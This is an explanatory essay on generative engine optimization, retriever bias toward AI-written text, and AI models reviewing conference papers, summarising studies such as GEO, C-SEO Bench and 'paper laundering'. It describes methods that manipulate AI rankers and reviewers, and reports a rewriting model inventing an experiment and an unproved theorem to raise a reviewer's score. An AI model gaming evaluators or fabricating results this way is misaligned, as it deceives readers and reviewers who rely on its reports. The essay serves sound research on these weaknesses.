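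By the late 2000s, companies known as content farms were producing pages mainly to attract visitors from Google. The best known, Demand Media, used software to predict which searches would bring in advertising money, then paid freelancers about $15 an article to cover them. Google responded in February 2011 with an update later called Panda. Its engineers had asked human testers which sites they would trust, and designed the update to reproduce those judgments. Google said Panda noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of US searches. Several article sites lost much of their traffic within days.

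Google never published its ranking formula, but it gave site owners a list of questions to ask themselves, such as whether they would trust the information in an article. Owners who had paid for pages that suited the old formula now had to pay again to improve or remove them, and SEO agencies sold advice on how to recover lost rankings.

AI search systems, which answer questions in prose and cite web pages, have created a trade similar to search-engine optimization. It is called generative engine optimization (GEO) and involves rewriting web content so that these systems cite or recommend it.

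### How AI search chooses what to cite

ChatGPT's search and Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries at the top of Google's results, typically find pages and then write an answer from them. Google can split a question into several related searches, as Search Engine Journal explains, so the pages it cites may not rank highly for the original question. An analysis by BrightEdge, a marketing software company, found that only about 17% of the citations in AI Overviews overlapped with the ordinary top ten results.

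For each search, a retriever picks candidate pages. A keyword retriever matches words in the question to words on the page, giving rare words more weight. A neural retriever converts the question and each page into lists of numbers called embeddings, and picks the pages whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. Pagan and colleagues also used embeddings to match CVs with job adverts. Some systems add a re-ranker, a model that reads the question together with each candidate page, to reorder the candidates. A language model then reads the top few pages and writes the answer.

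Style can matter at each stage, in different ways. A keyword retriever responds only to which words a page contains and how often. Neural retrievers and re-rankers can also respond to fluency and phrasing. The model that writes the answer can respond to anything in the text, including how authoritative it sounds, but it receives only pages that the earlier stages selected.

### Does rewriting a page help?

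In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "generative engine optimization" and tested the idea on 1,000 questions. For each question, they took the top five Google results and had GPT-3.5 write an answer that cited them. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had a language model rewrite it in one of nine ways, and generated the answer again.

"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" measured a page's visibility by the share of the answer that cited it. If 50 words of a 200-word answer are in sentences that cite only that page, its visibility is 25%, before an adjustment that gives earlier sentences more weight. Unmodified pages averaged 19.3%, close to the 20% expected if five sources were cited equally. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%, which is the source of the often repeated claim that GEO raises visibility by "up to 40%".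 On Perplexity, a commercial AI search engine, quotations raised visibility from 24.1% to 29.1%. Keyword stuffing, an old SEO trick, lowered visibility in both tests.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, tested most of the same rewrites and found almost no effect. They measured how many places earlier the answer cited a page after the rewrite. The table compares their results for ordinary web questions, with GPT-4o mini writing the answers, with the original gains:

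| Change to the page | Relative gain in visibility (*GEO*) | Places gained (*C-SEO Bench*) |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 41% | 0.00 |
| Add statistics | 31% | −0.53 |
| Improve fluency | 28% | 0.03 |
| Cite sources | 27% | 0.03 |
| Simplify the language | 14% | 0.02 |
| Sound more authoritative | 10% | −0.04 |

Across two tasks and six kinds of content, only three of 54 combinations of method and content produced a statistically significant gain. All three were for shop products or video games, and none used a rewriting method from the original paper on its own. The most successful method put a short summary for language models at the top of the page. For shop products, it moved a page up by an average of 0.36 places. Some pages moved further than the average, since only 26% moved up, while 13% moved down and the rest stayed where they were. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the answers, no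 method produced a significant gain.

Puerto and colleagues also changed the order of the pages given to the model. Putting a shop product first improved its citation by 2.77 places, nearly eight times as much as the best rewrite. A site therefore gains more by getting the retriever to rank it highly, which is what SEO has always tried to do, than by rewriting its pages to suit the model that writes the answer.

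The two studies measured different things, which explains some of the disagreement. An answer can devote more words to a page without citing it any earlier. Puerto and colleagues argue that word counts don't show which source the model prefers, and that the original gains look weaker after adjusting for position. The second argument is unconvincing, because the adjustment only reduces the gain from quotations from 43% to 41%. The studies also used different models, and GPT-3.5 may have been easier to influence.

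Both studies looked at what happens when many sites adopt the same method. In *C-SEO Bench*, the average gain fell towards zero, as in the adoption game. When Aggarwal and colleagues improved the fluency of all five pages, the average visibility at each Google rank stayed within about 5% of its starting value, but citing sources on all five raised the visibility of the fifth-ranked page by 115% and lowered that of the first by 30%. They suggest that GEO could help small sites compete with large ones. Large sites can add citations too, as all five pages did here, so the benefit to small sites would have to come from the answers relying less on Google's order.

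### Tests on current AI search systems

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, ran a test with newer models and real web pages. They invented 80 brands of unusual products, including an "active-layer thaw-bed planter", and published six versions of each product page. A program produced the original by filling in a template. Language models wrote the other five, each with a different GEO method. ChatGPT (with GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok opened the six pages and ranked them, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 received only the text. The table shows how often four of the versions came first, where chance alone would give 17%:

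| Version | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 76% | 66% | 68% | 3% |
| E-GEO | 5% | 8% | 8% | 41% |
| Added statistics | 10% | 5% | 11% | 1% |
| Original | 3% | 10% | 0% | 45% |

CORE is a method that revises a draft to move it up an AI model's rankings, using the model's ranking of the draft as feedback. Its success suggests that testing many versions on an evaluator works much better than a general instruction to improve the prose, as *E-GEO* also found for shop listings. The researchers had partly tuned the CORE texts on ChatGPT's rankings, which probably helped the texts rank higher there. Gemini and Grok, which weren't used for tuning, still ranked the texts first for about two thirds of the brands.

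Claude usually put the CORE version last, and Kong and colleagues don't establish why. Claude also refused to rank two of the brands, and Kong and colleagues suggest that the content may have triggered Anthropic's usage policy. A site owner who used CORE would have done very well with the other three assistants but very badly with Claude.

The test leaves out how AI systems find pages, the stage that mattered most in *C-SEO Bench*. The researchers gave the systems the pages' addresses, so the results don't show whether a rewrite helps a system find a page among millions. The six products were also identical apart from tiny price differences, so the models had little besides the text to choose by. The original pages came from a template, so the results don't show how the rewrites compare with skilled human writing.

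Gemini's result is also unstable. With equal prices and the links in random order, Gemini ranked CORE first for 82.5% of the brands, but in two tests with a fixed order it did so for only 24% and 29%. CORE's link came last in one of those tests and first in the other, so its position can't explain why CORE did so much worse in both.

The standard GEO instruction for adding statistics allows hypothetical figures. An automatic check found that all 80 descriptions written with it contained numbers that the product specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". These pages still came first on ChatGPT for 10% of the brands. The names of the methods had been visible on the pages, and when the researchers hid them, the share rose to 21%. The check flagged only one of the 80 descriptions written with CORE, the most successful method, so its success didn't depend on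 false numbers.

### Do retrievers prefer AI text?

A rewrite could also help a page at the retrieval stage, a possibility that Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) called source bias in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They used Llama 2 to rewrite every text in two collections, one of scientific abstracts and one of Wikipedia passages, then ran searches on the originals and rewrites together.

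ANCE, a neural retriever, ranked the correct human abstract first in 15.3% of searches and the correct AI rewrite first in 24.7%. BM25, a standard keyword retriever, ranked the human version first more often, in 26.7% of searches compared with 21.0% for the AI version. Dai and colleagues suggest that this is because people wrote the queries, so the wording was closer to that of the human texts. The advantage for AI text was largest with monoT5, a re-ranker, which put the AI version first about twice as often as the human one. Dai and colleagues' ChatGPT rewrites had a similar advantage with the neural models, but with BM25 neither version had an overall advantage.

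To check whether the rewrites were better, human judges compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which text was the rewrite. By majority vote, they rated the two versions equally relevant in 98 to 100% of pairs and equally well written in 86 to 90%. The judges were the researchers and their colleagues, which is not ideal, but better writing is still an unlikely explanation.

Their own explanation was that AI text is more predictable to the language models on which neural retrievers are built. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) developed this into the claim that retrievers overrate text with low perplexity. Later tests weaken this claim. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) measured perplexity with the retrievers' own networks and found that it matched relevance barely better than chance. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural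 Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, the correlation between perplexity and the scores retrievers gave to 57.6 million question-passage pairs was at most 0.03 in absolute value, which would explain about a tenth of one per cent of the variation in scores.

Xion and Nejdl reproduced the original bias, but noticed that the retrievers had all been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of Bing questions with passages that people had marked as relevant. So they tested a retriever called Contriever before and after this training. Before the training, Contriever ranked the right human abstract first in 27.7% of searches and its AI rewrite first in 22.7%. Afterwards, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Other retrievers that hadn't been trained on MS MARCO favoured human text in one collection and AI text in the other.

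*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* found the same pattern in tests of 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text in all 70 of their tests, though not always significantly. Results for general-purpose embedding models were mixed, and one of them, BCE, favoured human text in 12 of the 14 collections. Retrievers probably learn to prefer AI text partly because passages marked as relevant tend to be more fluent and use slightly more specific words, as do AI rewrites.

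The effect is usually modest. If a search engine gave human and AI versions equal prominence in its top five results, each would have a 50% share. On MS MARCO's own questions, the five biased retrievers gave AI text a share of between 51% and 56%. The largest share in any collection was 67%. As in the résumé tests, each text competed with a rewrite of itself. Search engines can also rank pages by links and site reputation, so the bias will rarely lift a poor page above a good one.

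The bias could still grow as more of the web becomes AI-written. Xion and Nejdl found that retrievers they had trained on AI-written passages showed a pronounced preference for AI text, and *Generative Ghost* reported a similar result for video.

### How much of what AI search cites is AI-written

If AI search strongly favoured AI text, AI-written pages should appear often among its sources. Several groups have counted these pages using detectors that estimate whether an AI wrote a text, though most of the groups sell something related to the result.

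For *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), university researchers Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search systems and ran the cited pages through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. About 16% of the 19,154 pages they could read appeared to be AI-written. Copilot cited such pages most, at 27.8% of its sources, followed by Gemini (14.7%), Perplexity (9.4%) and ChatGPT (7.3%). The rates for individual systems are probably too low, because the researchers divided by all cited pages, including those they couldn't read.

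In a check of its accuracy, Pangram correctly identified all 200 human texts but missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had reported to be publishing AI text. If all of those articles were AI-written, the true share of AI-written pages among those cited is above 16%. Most of the AI-written pages came from little-known sites. The 25 most cited sites, which include Wikipedia and government sites, received 24% of all citations but supplied only 3% of the AI-written pages.

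Graphite, a search-engine optimization agency, published a similar count in *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* It used Surfer's AI detector on data from June 2025 and classed 18% of the articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity as AI-written, against 14% of those in Google's results and 7% of those ranked first. Graphite puts the detector's false positive rate at 4.2% and its false negative rate at 0.6%. Correcting for these errors lowers the three figures to about 14.5%, 10% and 3%.

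These shares are far below AI's share of new articles. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports Graphite's estimate that AI has written about half of new articles since late 2024. Graphite concludes that AI content performs badly in search. However, many of the cited pages are older than ChatGPT or belong to well-known sites, while Graphite's estimate of new articles comes from a random sample of newly published pages. A new human-written article on an unknown site might do just as badly.

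Other counts seem to show the opposite. *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* (Ong, 2025) reports figures from Ahrefs, which sells SEO tools. Ahrefs' own detector classed 3.6% of the pages cited in AI Overviews as purely AI-written, 8.6% as purely human and 87.8% as a mixture. The article's title is true only if mixed pages count as AI content, because purely human pages were more than twice as common as purely AI-written ones.

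*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) makes a more careful comparison for questions about subjects such as health and money. AI Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for how highly the pages ranked. Most of the difference came from cited pages that were not among the retrieved results. One of the researchers, Jonathan Gillham, runs a company that sells an AI detector. This comparison is the closest to a test of bias, but AI-written pages may also cover different topics or answer questions more directly, and controlling for rank doesn't remove those differences.

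The choice of detector can matter as much as the choice of search engine. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two detectors on 20,100 pages from a control period, when AI-written pages should have been very rare. An open detector flagged 1,593 of them (8%), while Pangram 4 flagged two. A study that used the open detector without correcting for false positives could report that 8% of cited pages were AI-written when none were.

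AI-written pages aren't necessarily unreliable, and AI search can cite good sites. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the sites cited in AI Overviews were generally more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results for the same search.

### GEO and SEO compared

AI search rewards much of what SEO already provided, because a page has to reach the model before its prose can help. Links from other sites were harder to fake than keywords because somebody else had to provide them, and AI search may likewise give more weight to what others write. *User First Intelligence* (2026) summarises experiments in which AI search engines favoured independent sources over companies' own pages more than Google did. A company might therefore gain more from a good review on another site than from rewriting its own page.

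Google's engineers wrote much of its ranking formula and chose to keep it secret. AI search companies don't publish their rules either, and they couldn't fully state them, because part of each rule lies in preferences a model learned in training. Site owners can still experiment, as they did with Google, but the results are less consistent. When Kong and colleagues repeated the same request, ChatGPT chose the same winner for only 80% of the brands. Any two of the three search systems they tested agreed on the winner for 49 to 66% of the brands.

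With Panda, Google showed that it could find a tactic it disliked and demote the pages that used it. An AI search company can retrain its retriever or replace the model that writes the answers, but it may find it hard to remove one preference without affecting others. *Cocktail* (2024), a collection of tests for retrievers, found that those that ranked pages most accurately also tended to be more biased towards AI text, so correcting the bias might make results worse. A company can also change its system's preferences unintentionally, as Google did when a new version of Gemini picked different products in the ACES shop.

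Telling the system whether a human or an AI wrote each page might not solve the problem. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, models given this information could favour sources labelled as human-written. Site owners would then have a reason to hide their use of AI, and the search company would need a reliable detector to catch them.

The kinds of business that sell help with SEO also sell help with AI search. Ahrefs, Semrush and Moz built their SEO tools for ordinary search, and newer companies such as Alhena AI and Kime track how often AI assistants mention a brand, according to Ghose Chowdhury. These companies have an interest in persuading site owners that AI search needs separate work. The results of Puerto and colleagues suggest that owners should be sceptical of generic rewriting, but those of Kong and colleagues suggest that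 a tool that tests many versions of a page against the assistants could be worth paying for.

Sites' gains from SEO and GEO cancel out, though not completely. Only one page can be first in Google's results. An AI answer can cite more sources if there are more good ones, and in the test by Allaham and Diakopoulos, ChatGPT cited almost 15 per answer and Gemini about seven. But readers have limited attention, so pages still compete for space in the answer. SEO also led some owners to make their sites faster and clearer, which helped visitors even when it didn't improve a site's rank. GEO could also help visitors if it led owners to add real sources and accurate figures.

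### When the search company also sells the text

Unlike in earlier search-engine optimization, the company that ranks a page may now also supply the tool that wrote it. Google made money from content farms because many of them showed its adverts, but it didn't sell the articles, which companies such as Demand Media paid freelancers to write. Google now offers Gemini, which can write a web page, and runs a search engine whose rankings affect how many people see that page. OpenAI sells ChatGPT as both a writing tool and a search tool. Both companies could therefore gain by favouring text from their own models, as LinkedIn could in hiring.

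There is little sign so far that AI models favour pages rewritten by their own maker's models. OpenAI's models wrote all the rewrites in the test by Kong and colleagues, yet Gemini and Grok ranked the CORE versions first almost as often as ChatGPT did, and a DeepSeek model did so even more often. *C-SEO Bench* gives a weak hint of favouritism. GPT-4o mini wrote all its rewrites, and for shop products these had little average effect when GPT-4o mini also wrote the answers, but lowered a page by between 0.3 and 0.8 places when Claude 3.5 Haiku did. For web questions, the two models treated the rewrites much alike. The difference for products may simply come from Claude ranking sales language lower.

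Web pages have also become much cheaper to produce. Demand Media paid about $15 per article, which limited how many it could publish, whereas a language model can write one for a few cents. The gate tax on a single page is therefore small, and almost any supplier's model will do. The larger burden falls on search companies and readers, who have to sort through far more pages. In March 2024 Google banned producing pages in bulk mainly to manipulate its rankings, whether people or AI write them. Because the ban depends on the pages' purpose, it doesn't stop Google from selling AI that writes web pages.

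## Research papers reviewed by language models

Easily generated text burdens academic conferences as well as search companies. Submissions to the large machine-learning conferences have grown faster than the supply of qualified reviewers. Like the accounting applicant, authors compete for a limited number of places, and their reader may be a language model. But a paper also contains data, proofs and experiments, so its prose ought to matter less than an advert's.

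### How much reviewing AI does

A paper submitted to a major machine learning conference typically gets three or four scored reviews, and a senior researcher called an area chair then recommends a decision. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compares these conferences' rules on AI and finds little agreement. ICLR let reviewers use language models to write reviews in 2026, while NeurIPS had banned this in 2025. ICML ran two policies side by side in 2026, one banning all use of language models and the other letting reviewers use them to help understand papers and polish reviews.

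Bans are hard to enforce. ICML used watermarked PDFs to catch reviewers who broke a ban they had agreed to, and flagged about 1% of all reviews. Reviewers at these conferences are often authors too, and ICML rejected 497 papers in response, about 2% of submissions. The real rate of violations was probably much higher. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 22.5% of reviewers under ICML's ban admitted using a language model anyway. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered, so these figures are rough.

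Some conferences commission AI reviews themselves. The 2026 AAAI conference added one to each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers and showed it to the people deciding on the paper. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes this pilot. According to Baumann and colleagues, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, such as spotting technical errors, but thought them more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain errors. NeurIPS and EMNLP, a conference on language processing, ran more cautious experiments in 2026. EMNLP showed the AI reviews only to authors and did not use them in decisions.

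Undeclared AI reviews are common as well. The detector Pangram classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues compared reviews with final decisions for 14,174 papers, 57% of which had at least one such review. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) used a method based on word frequencies and found substantial AI text in 27% of reviews at ICLR 2025 and in up to 49% of area chairs' summaries. This method also counts reviews that people wrote with AI help, so the lower figure for 2026 doesn't mean that AI use fell.

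People still make the decisions, and so far AI assistance seems to change few of them. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned some of ICML's papers and reviewers to the two policies. The permissive policy made reviews 5.5 to 7% longer but had almost no effect on scores or acceptance. The experiment compared policies, not reviewers with and without AI, and the widespread rule-breaking would have narrowed any difference. Area chairs may also give AI reviews less weight. At ICLR 2026, an accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one 82% of the time based on human reviews alone, but 71% of the time based on AI reviews alone.

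### Human papers against AI papers

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of human and AI papers. The researchers took 100 human submissions to ICLR, ten on each of ten topics, and had AI write a competing paper from each one's keywords. DeepSeek-R1 proposed the idea, and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the paper. The AI predicted its results because running real experiments would have been slow and expensive. To stop it from inventing a breakthrough, the researchers capped each predicted improvement at the one in the matching human paper. They have since rerun the simulation with 2026 models as reviewers.

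The review process imitated a conference's, with the same model playing the reviewers, authors and area chair. Three reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, read the authors' reply and scored the paper again, and the area chair added a seventh score. A paper passed if the seven scores averaged at least 6. On a separate set of 100 human-written papers, half of them accepted by ICLR, this procedure matched ICLR's decision 80% of the time with GPT-5.5, 78% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 66% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

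| Reviewer model | Average score, human papers | Average score, AI papers | Human papers accepted | AI papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The AI papers scored 0.14 to 0.33 points higher, and their acceptance rate was 9 to 24 percentage points higher. A small difference in scores could have this large an effect on acceptance because many papers scored close to 6. The reviewers showed no sign of favouring their own model family. DeepSeek models wrote all the AI papers, but GPT-5.5 gave them a larger advantage than the DeepSeek reviewer did.

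The AI reviewers also did not undervalue the human papers on average. The real ICLR reviewers had given these papers about 5.4, almost the same as GPT-5.5, and the other two models scored them higher. Any bias in the comparison would therefore be toward overrating the AI papers, but people would have to score those papers too to confirm this.

### Is the gap a bias?

Li and colleagues had people judge only the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers had most favoured the AI paper. Two annotators judged each pair without knowing which paper was AI-written. They preferred the human paper 56.7% of the time and the AI paper 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

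Choosing the most extreme pairs exaggerates how much people disagree with the AI reviewer. Suppose the reviewer makes random mistakes but has no overall bias towards human or AI papers. The pairs in which it most favours the AI paper will mostly be those in which its mistakes helped that paper, so people who judge these pairs will often disagree with it. A random sample of pairs would have avoided this problem.

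The percentages also come from only 30 judgments, of which 17 favored the human paper, 10 favored the AI paper and 3 were ties. If the annotators had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about a quarter of the time. Three of the 13 annotators were co-authors of the study. On the other hand, the researchers removed figures, references and appendices to hide who had written each paper, which may have made the human papers in particular look incomplete.

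The papers in each pair shared only a topic, so they differed in ideas as well as style. Capping the predicted improvements stopped the AI from reporting larger gains than the human authors, but its results could still be tidier than real ones, because real experiments also produce failures and odd exceptions that authors have to explain. A human or AI reviewer who takes the tidier results at face value may reasonably think the paper stronger.

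Subject matter may also explain some of the gap. The AI reviewers gave low scores to human-written papers about the failures and risks of AI models, such as audits for unfairness. They rated these papers 0.31 to 0.48 points lower than matched papers that proposed new methods and had the same score from human reviewers. AI-written papers, by contrast, tended to propose something positive. Authors can't easily fix this by polishing a critical paper. GPT-5.5 gave such papers an average score of 5.00 at first and 4.75 after five rounds of AI revision.

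Low-scoring papers did gain when the researchers had a model revise them using the AI reviews. After one round, the human-written ones scored about 0.3 points higher on average. Some of this gain probably reflects real improvement, since annotators found that the revisions addressed 81 of 174 criticisms that rewriting alone could fix. But papers chosen for their low scores tend to score higher on a second review even if nobody changes them.

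A separate test comes closer to isolating style by having a model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content, including the results. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. The average stayed below the pass mark of 6, but a paper that started at 5.8 and gained the same quarter of a point would have passed. Li and colleagues don't name the reviewer model for this test, though the starting average matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. People didn't judge the polished versions, so part of the gain could be a fair reward for clearer writing. In the first test of AI–AI bias, human judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts.

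### Confident and hesitant writing

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, changed one feature of style at a time to find out which ones matter. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hesitant version of each of 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted. They told it to keep every claim, number and citation and change only how firmly the claims were worded. A confident version might use "demonstrates" where a hesitant one would use "appears to suggest". Six models then reviewed each version separately.

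| Reviewer model | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Average, original | Average, confident | Average, hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 |
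| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 |

All six models scored the confident version higher, by an average that ranged from 0.14 points for GPT-5.5 to 0.78 for GLM 4.7. The effect on decisions depended on how close a model's scores were to the pass mark. With a pass mark of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hesitant one. Gemma and Qwen scored nearly every paper far above the mark, so the style changed almost none of their decisions.

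Most of the effect is a penalty for hesitation. The hesitant versions contained 13.6 hedging words such as "may" or "likely" per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hesitant versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above them. Inserting hedges into the confident versions lowered their scores with all three models tested. Adding emphatic words such as "clearly" to the hesitant versions lowered their scores further.

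The models gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness and for the strength of the experiments, even though the evidence was the same in the hesitant versions. A careful reader might also mark down a hesitant paper, since hedges normally show how far authors trust their own evidence. The study had no human judges, so it can't establish whether hedging would have affected people's marks less.

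The originals' scores are evidence against a simple preference for AI text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash both scored the original papers higher than either of Claude's rewrites. Gemini's average score fell by more than half a point when Claude rewrote a paper to sound more confident. Style may not fully explain the lower scores, because the rewrites also left out references to appendices, as instructed, which could have made the papers look less thorough. Some of the originals had probably already been edited with a language model.

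The researchers also had Claude imitate the academic English of native and non-native speakers, without introducing mistakes into either version. No model's overall scores differed significantly between the two. Four of the six models gave the native-sounding version slightly higher marks for clarity, a criterion on which a difference would be appropriate. A researcher who writes correct but plain English therefore seems to lose little with these reviewers, and could get most of the benefit of confident writing by deleting unnecessary hedges by hand.

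### Paper laundering

Authors can also use an AI review to revise a paper. Baumann and colleagues use the term "paper laundering" for a fully automatic rewrite that raises an AI reviewer's score without improving the science. They had a model review each of 60 ICLR 2026 papers, then gave the paper and the review to GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.4 with instructions to achieve a higher score. Across all 24 combinations of two rewriting models, four versions of the instructions and three reviewer models, the average score rose by 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents.

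Baumann and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to style. They found many more emphatic words, such as "robust", in the rewrites than in the original passages, but also 78% more hedging words. In the confidence study, extra hedges lowered scores, so a more confident tone is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The rewriter had the reviewer's list of criticisms, so it could also soften claims listed as too strong or add explanations listed as missing.

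The researchers read five of the rewrites that had gained at least a point, and found an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures in one and a new theorem without a proof in another. The 0.45-point gain therefore combines the effects of style, answers to specific criticisms and fabrication, which the study doesn't separate. A human reviewer might also have missed the invented experiment.

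GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which Baumann and colleagues link to self-preference. But only GPT models did the rewriting, so the difference could also mean that GPT reviewers are easier to influence. A test with Claude as the rewriter would help distinguish the two explanations.

These experiments suggest that AI reviewers reward features that a language model can easily add to a text, and that AI authorship by itself does little to raise a score. A generic rewrite can lower the score, as the confidence study found. A rewrite that addresses the reviewer's own complaints works better, as CORE's repeated revisions did with AI search. At 25 cents a paper, the gate tax is small enough for poorer researchers to afford. Readers may lose more, because the laundered papers' abstracts and introductions were 6.5% more similar to one another than the originals' were,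 and some contained untested claims.

For now, the reward at a real conference is also small. If an author launders a paper and AI writes about a fifth of its reviews, the paper's expected average score rises by 0.09 points (0.21 × 0.45), assuming the changes don't affect human reviewers' scores. An official AI review of every paper would increase the gain if area chairs relied on it. As in the adoption game, authors would gain little once everyone laundered their papers.

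### What happened in real reviews

If AI reviewers strongly favoured AI text, the preference should appear in the records of past conferences. Sharma and colleagues looked for it in more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, and at first seemed to find it. At ICLR, reviews written with AI help scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than other reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.

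Most of the apparent advantage for AI-assisted papers arose because AI-assisted reviews avoid low scores, whoever wrote the paper. Suppose people give weak papers a 4 and strong ones a 7, while an AI reviewer gives every paper a 6.5. The AI reviewer scores weak papers 2.5 points higher than people do and strong ones half a point lower. If AI-assisted papers are more often weak, as they were in these records, the AI reviewer will appear to favour them even if it ignores their style. When Sharma and colleagues compared AI-assisted and other reviews of the same paper, the advantage fell from 0.38 points to 0.10, which was not statistically significant. Among accepted papers, they found no significant advantage.

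In the same study, GPT-4o wrote complete reviews with no person involved. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7. It scored AI-assisted papers 2.2 points higher than human reviewers did, and other papers 1.6 points higher, but the two gaps were almost the same among accepted papers.

This is good evidence against a large preference for AI text in real reviewing, but it can't rule out a modest one. The method flagged only 3.3% of papers at the latest ICLR in the study as substantially AI-assisted, while surveys suggest that most researchers use language models somewhere in their work, so the "human" group must have included many lightly polished papers. If AI reviewers rewarded light polish, as they did in the simulation by Li and colleagues, both groups would have benefited and the comparison would not have shown the effect.

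### Declaring the use of AI

Conferences increasingly require authors to state how they used AI. ICLR has made a section on this compulsory for its 2027 conference. If the statement itself lowers a paper's score, authors have a reason to use AI and hide it.

In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) tested how statements about AI use affect AI reviewers' ratings. They took 150 of the 2027 submissions and replaced only the AI-use statement in each. The new statements ranged from no AI use, through help with writing, code or research and an AI agent that planned and ran the experiments under the authors' review, to AI doing everything. Six AI reviewers produced 23,652 reviews. The table shows how much each statement changed the average rating (on a scale from 0 to 10) compared with "no AI", when the reviewers gave only a rating. Asterisks mark statistically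 significant changes.

| Reviewer | Writing help | AI research agent | AI did everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev (most likely rating) | −0.01 | −0.11* | −2.42* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.45* |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −0.05 | −0.19* | −0.37* |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.07 | −0.14 | −4.12* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.42* |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.06 | −0.48* | −0.52* |

Jev is a model that returns probabilities for each possible rating instead of writing text. The others are ordinary language models, and they usually gave smaller penalties when they wrote a full review before rating the paper. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash's penalty for a paper by AI alone shrank from 4.12 points to 0.51.

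An author who discloses using AI only to polish a paper therefore risks little with these reviewers. The results for help with code and research were similar, and the margins of error rule out an average penalty of more than about 0.2 points for any of the three kinds of help. A penalty near that limit could still cancel much of the quarter of a point that polishing gained in the simulation by Li and colleagues, but the best estimates are close to zero.

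Authors who used an AI agent have more reason to be vague about it. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4% of papers, ICLR's rate in 2026, based on a single AI review. They then added a disclosure of agent use to one accepted paper at a time. The reviewers that penalised agents then rejected 8 to 18% of the accepted papers, on top of those that a second review would have rejected anyway. Each author would probably be hurt less if everyone disclosed, since the penalty would then fall on their rivals too.

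These reviewers lowered their ratings without checking any code or data, and the experiments were the same in every version, though a reviewer may have grounds to distrust experiments that an AI ran. Authors can avoid the penalty without lying outright by making a vague disclosure. Some of the real statements in the sample say only that AI was used to "assist with writing this paper", which could mean correcting the grammar or drafting the whole text.

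Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring authors to state how they used AI, but consider not showing the statement to the AI reviewer. That would remove the penalty for disclosure and preserve the record. It wouldn't help with human reviewers who recognise AI text themselves, and they can react more harshly.

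## Admissions essays and freelance bids: when human readers mark AI writing down

In the conference records that Sharma and colleagues studied, reviewers who wrote without AI also rated weak papers with detectable AI text about a point lower than other weak papers on a ten-point scale. Their ratings of strong papers showed no such difference.

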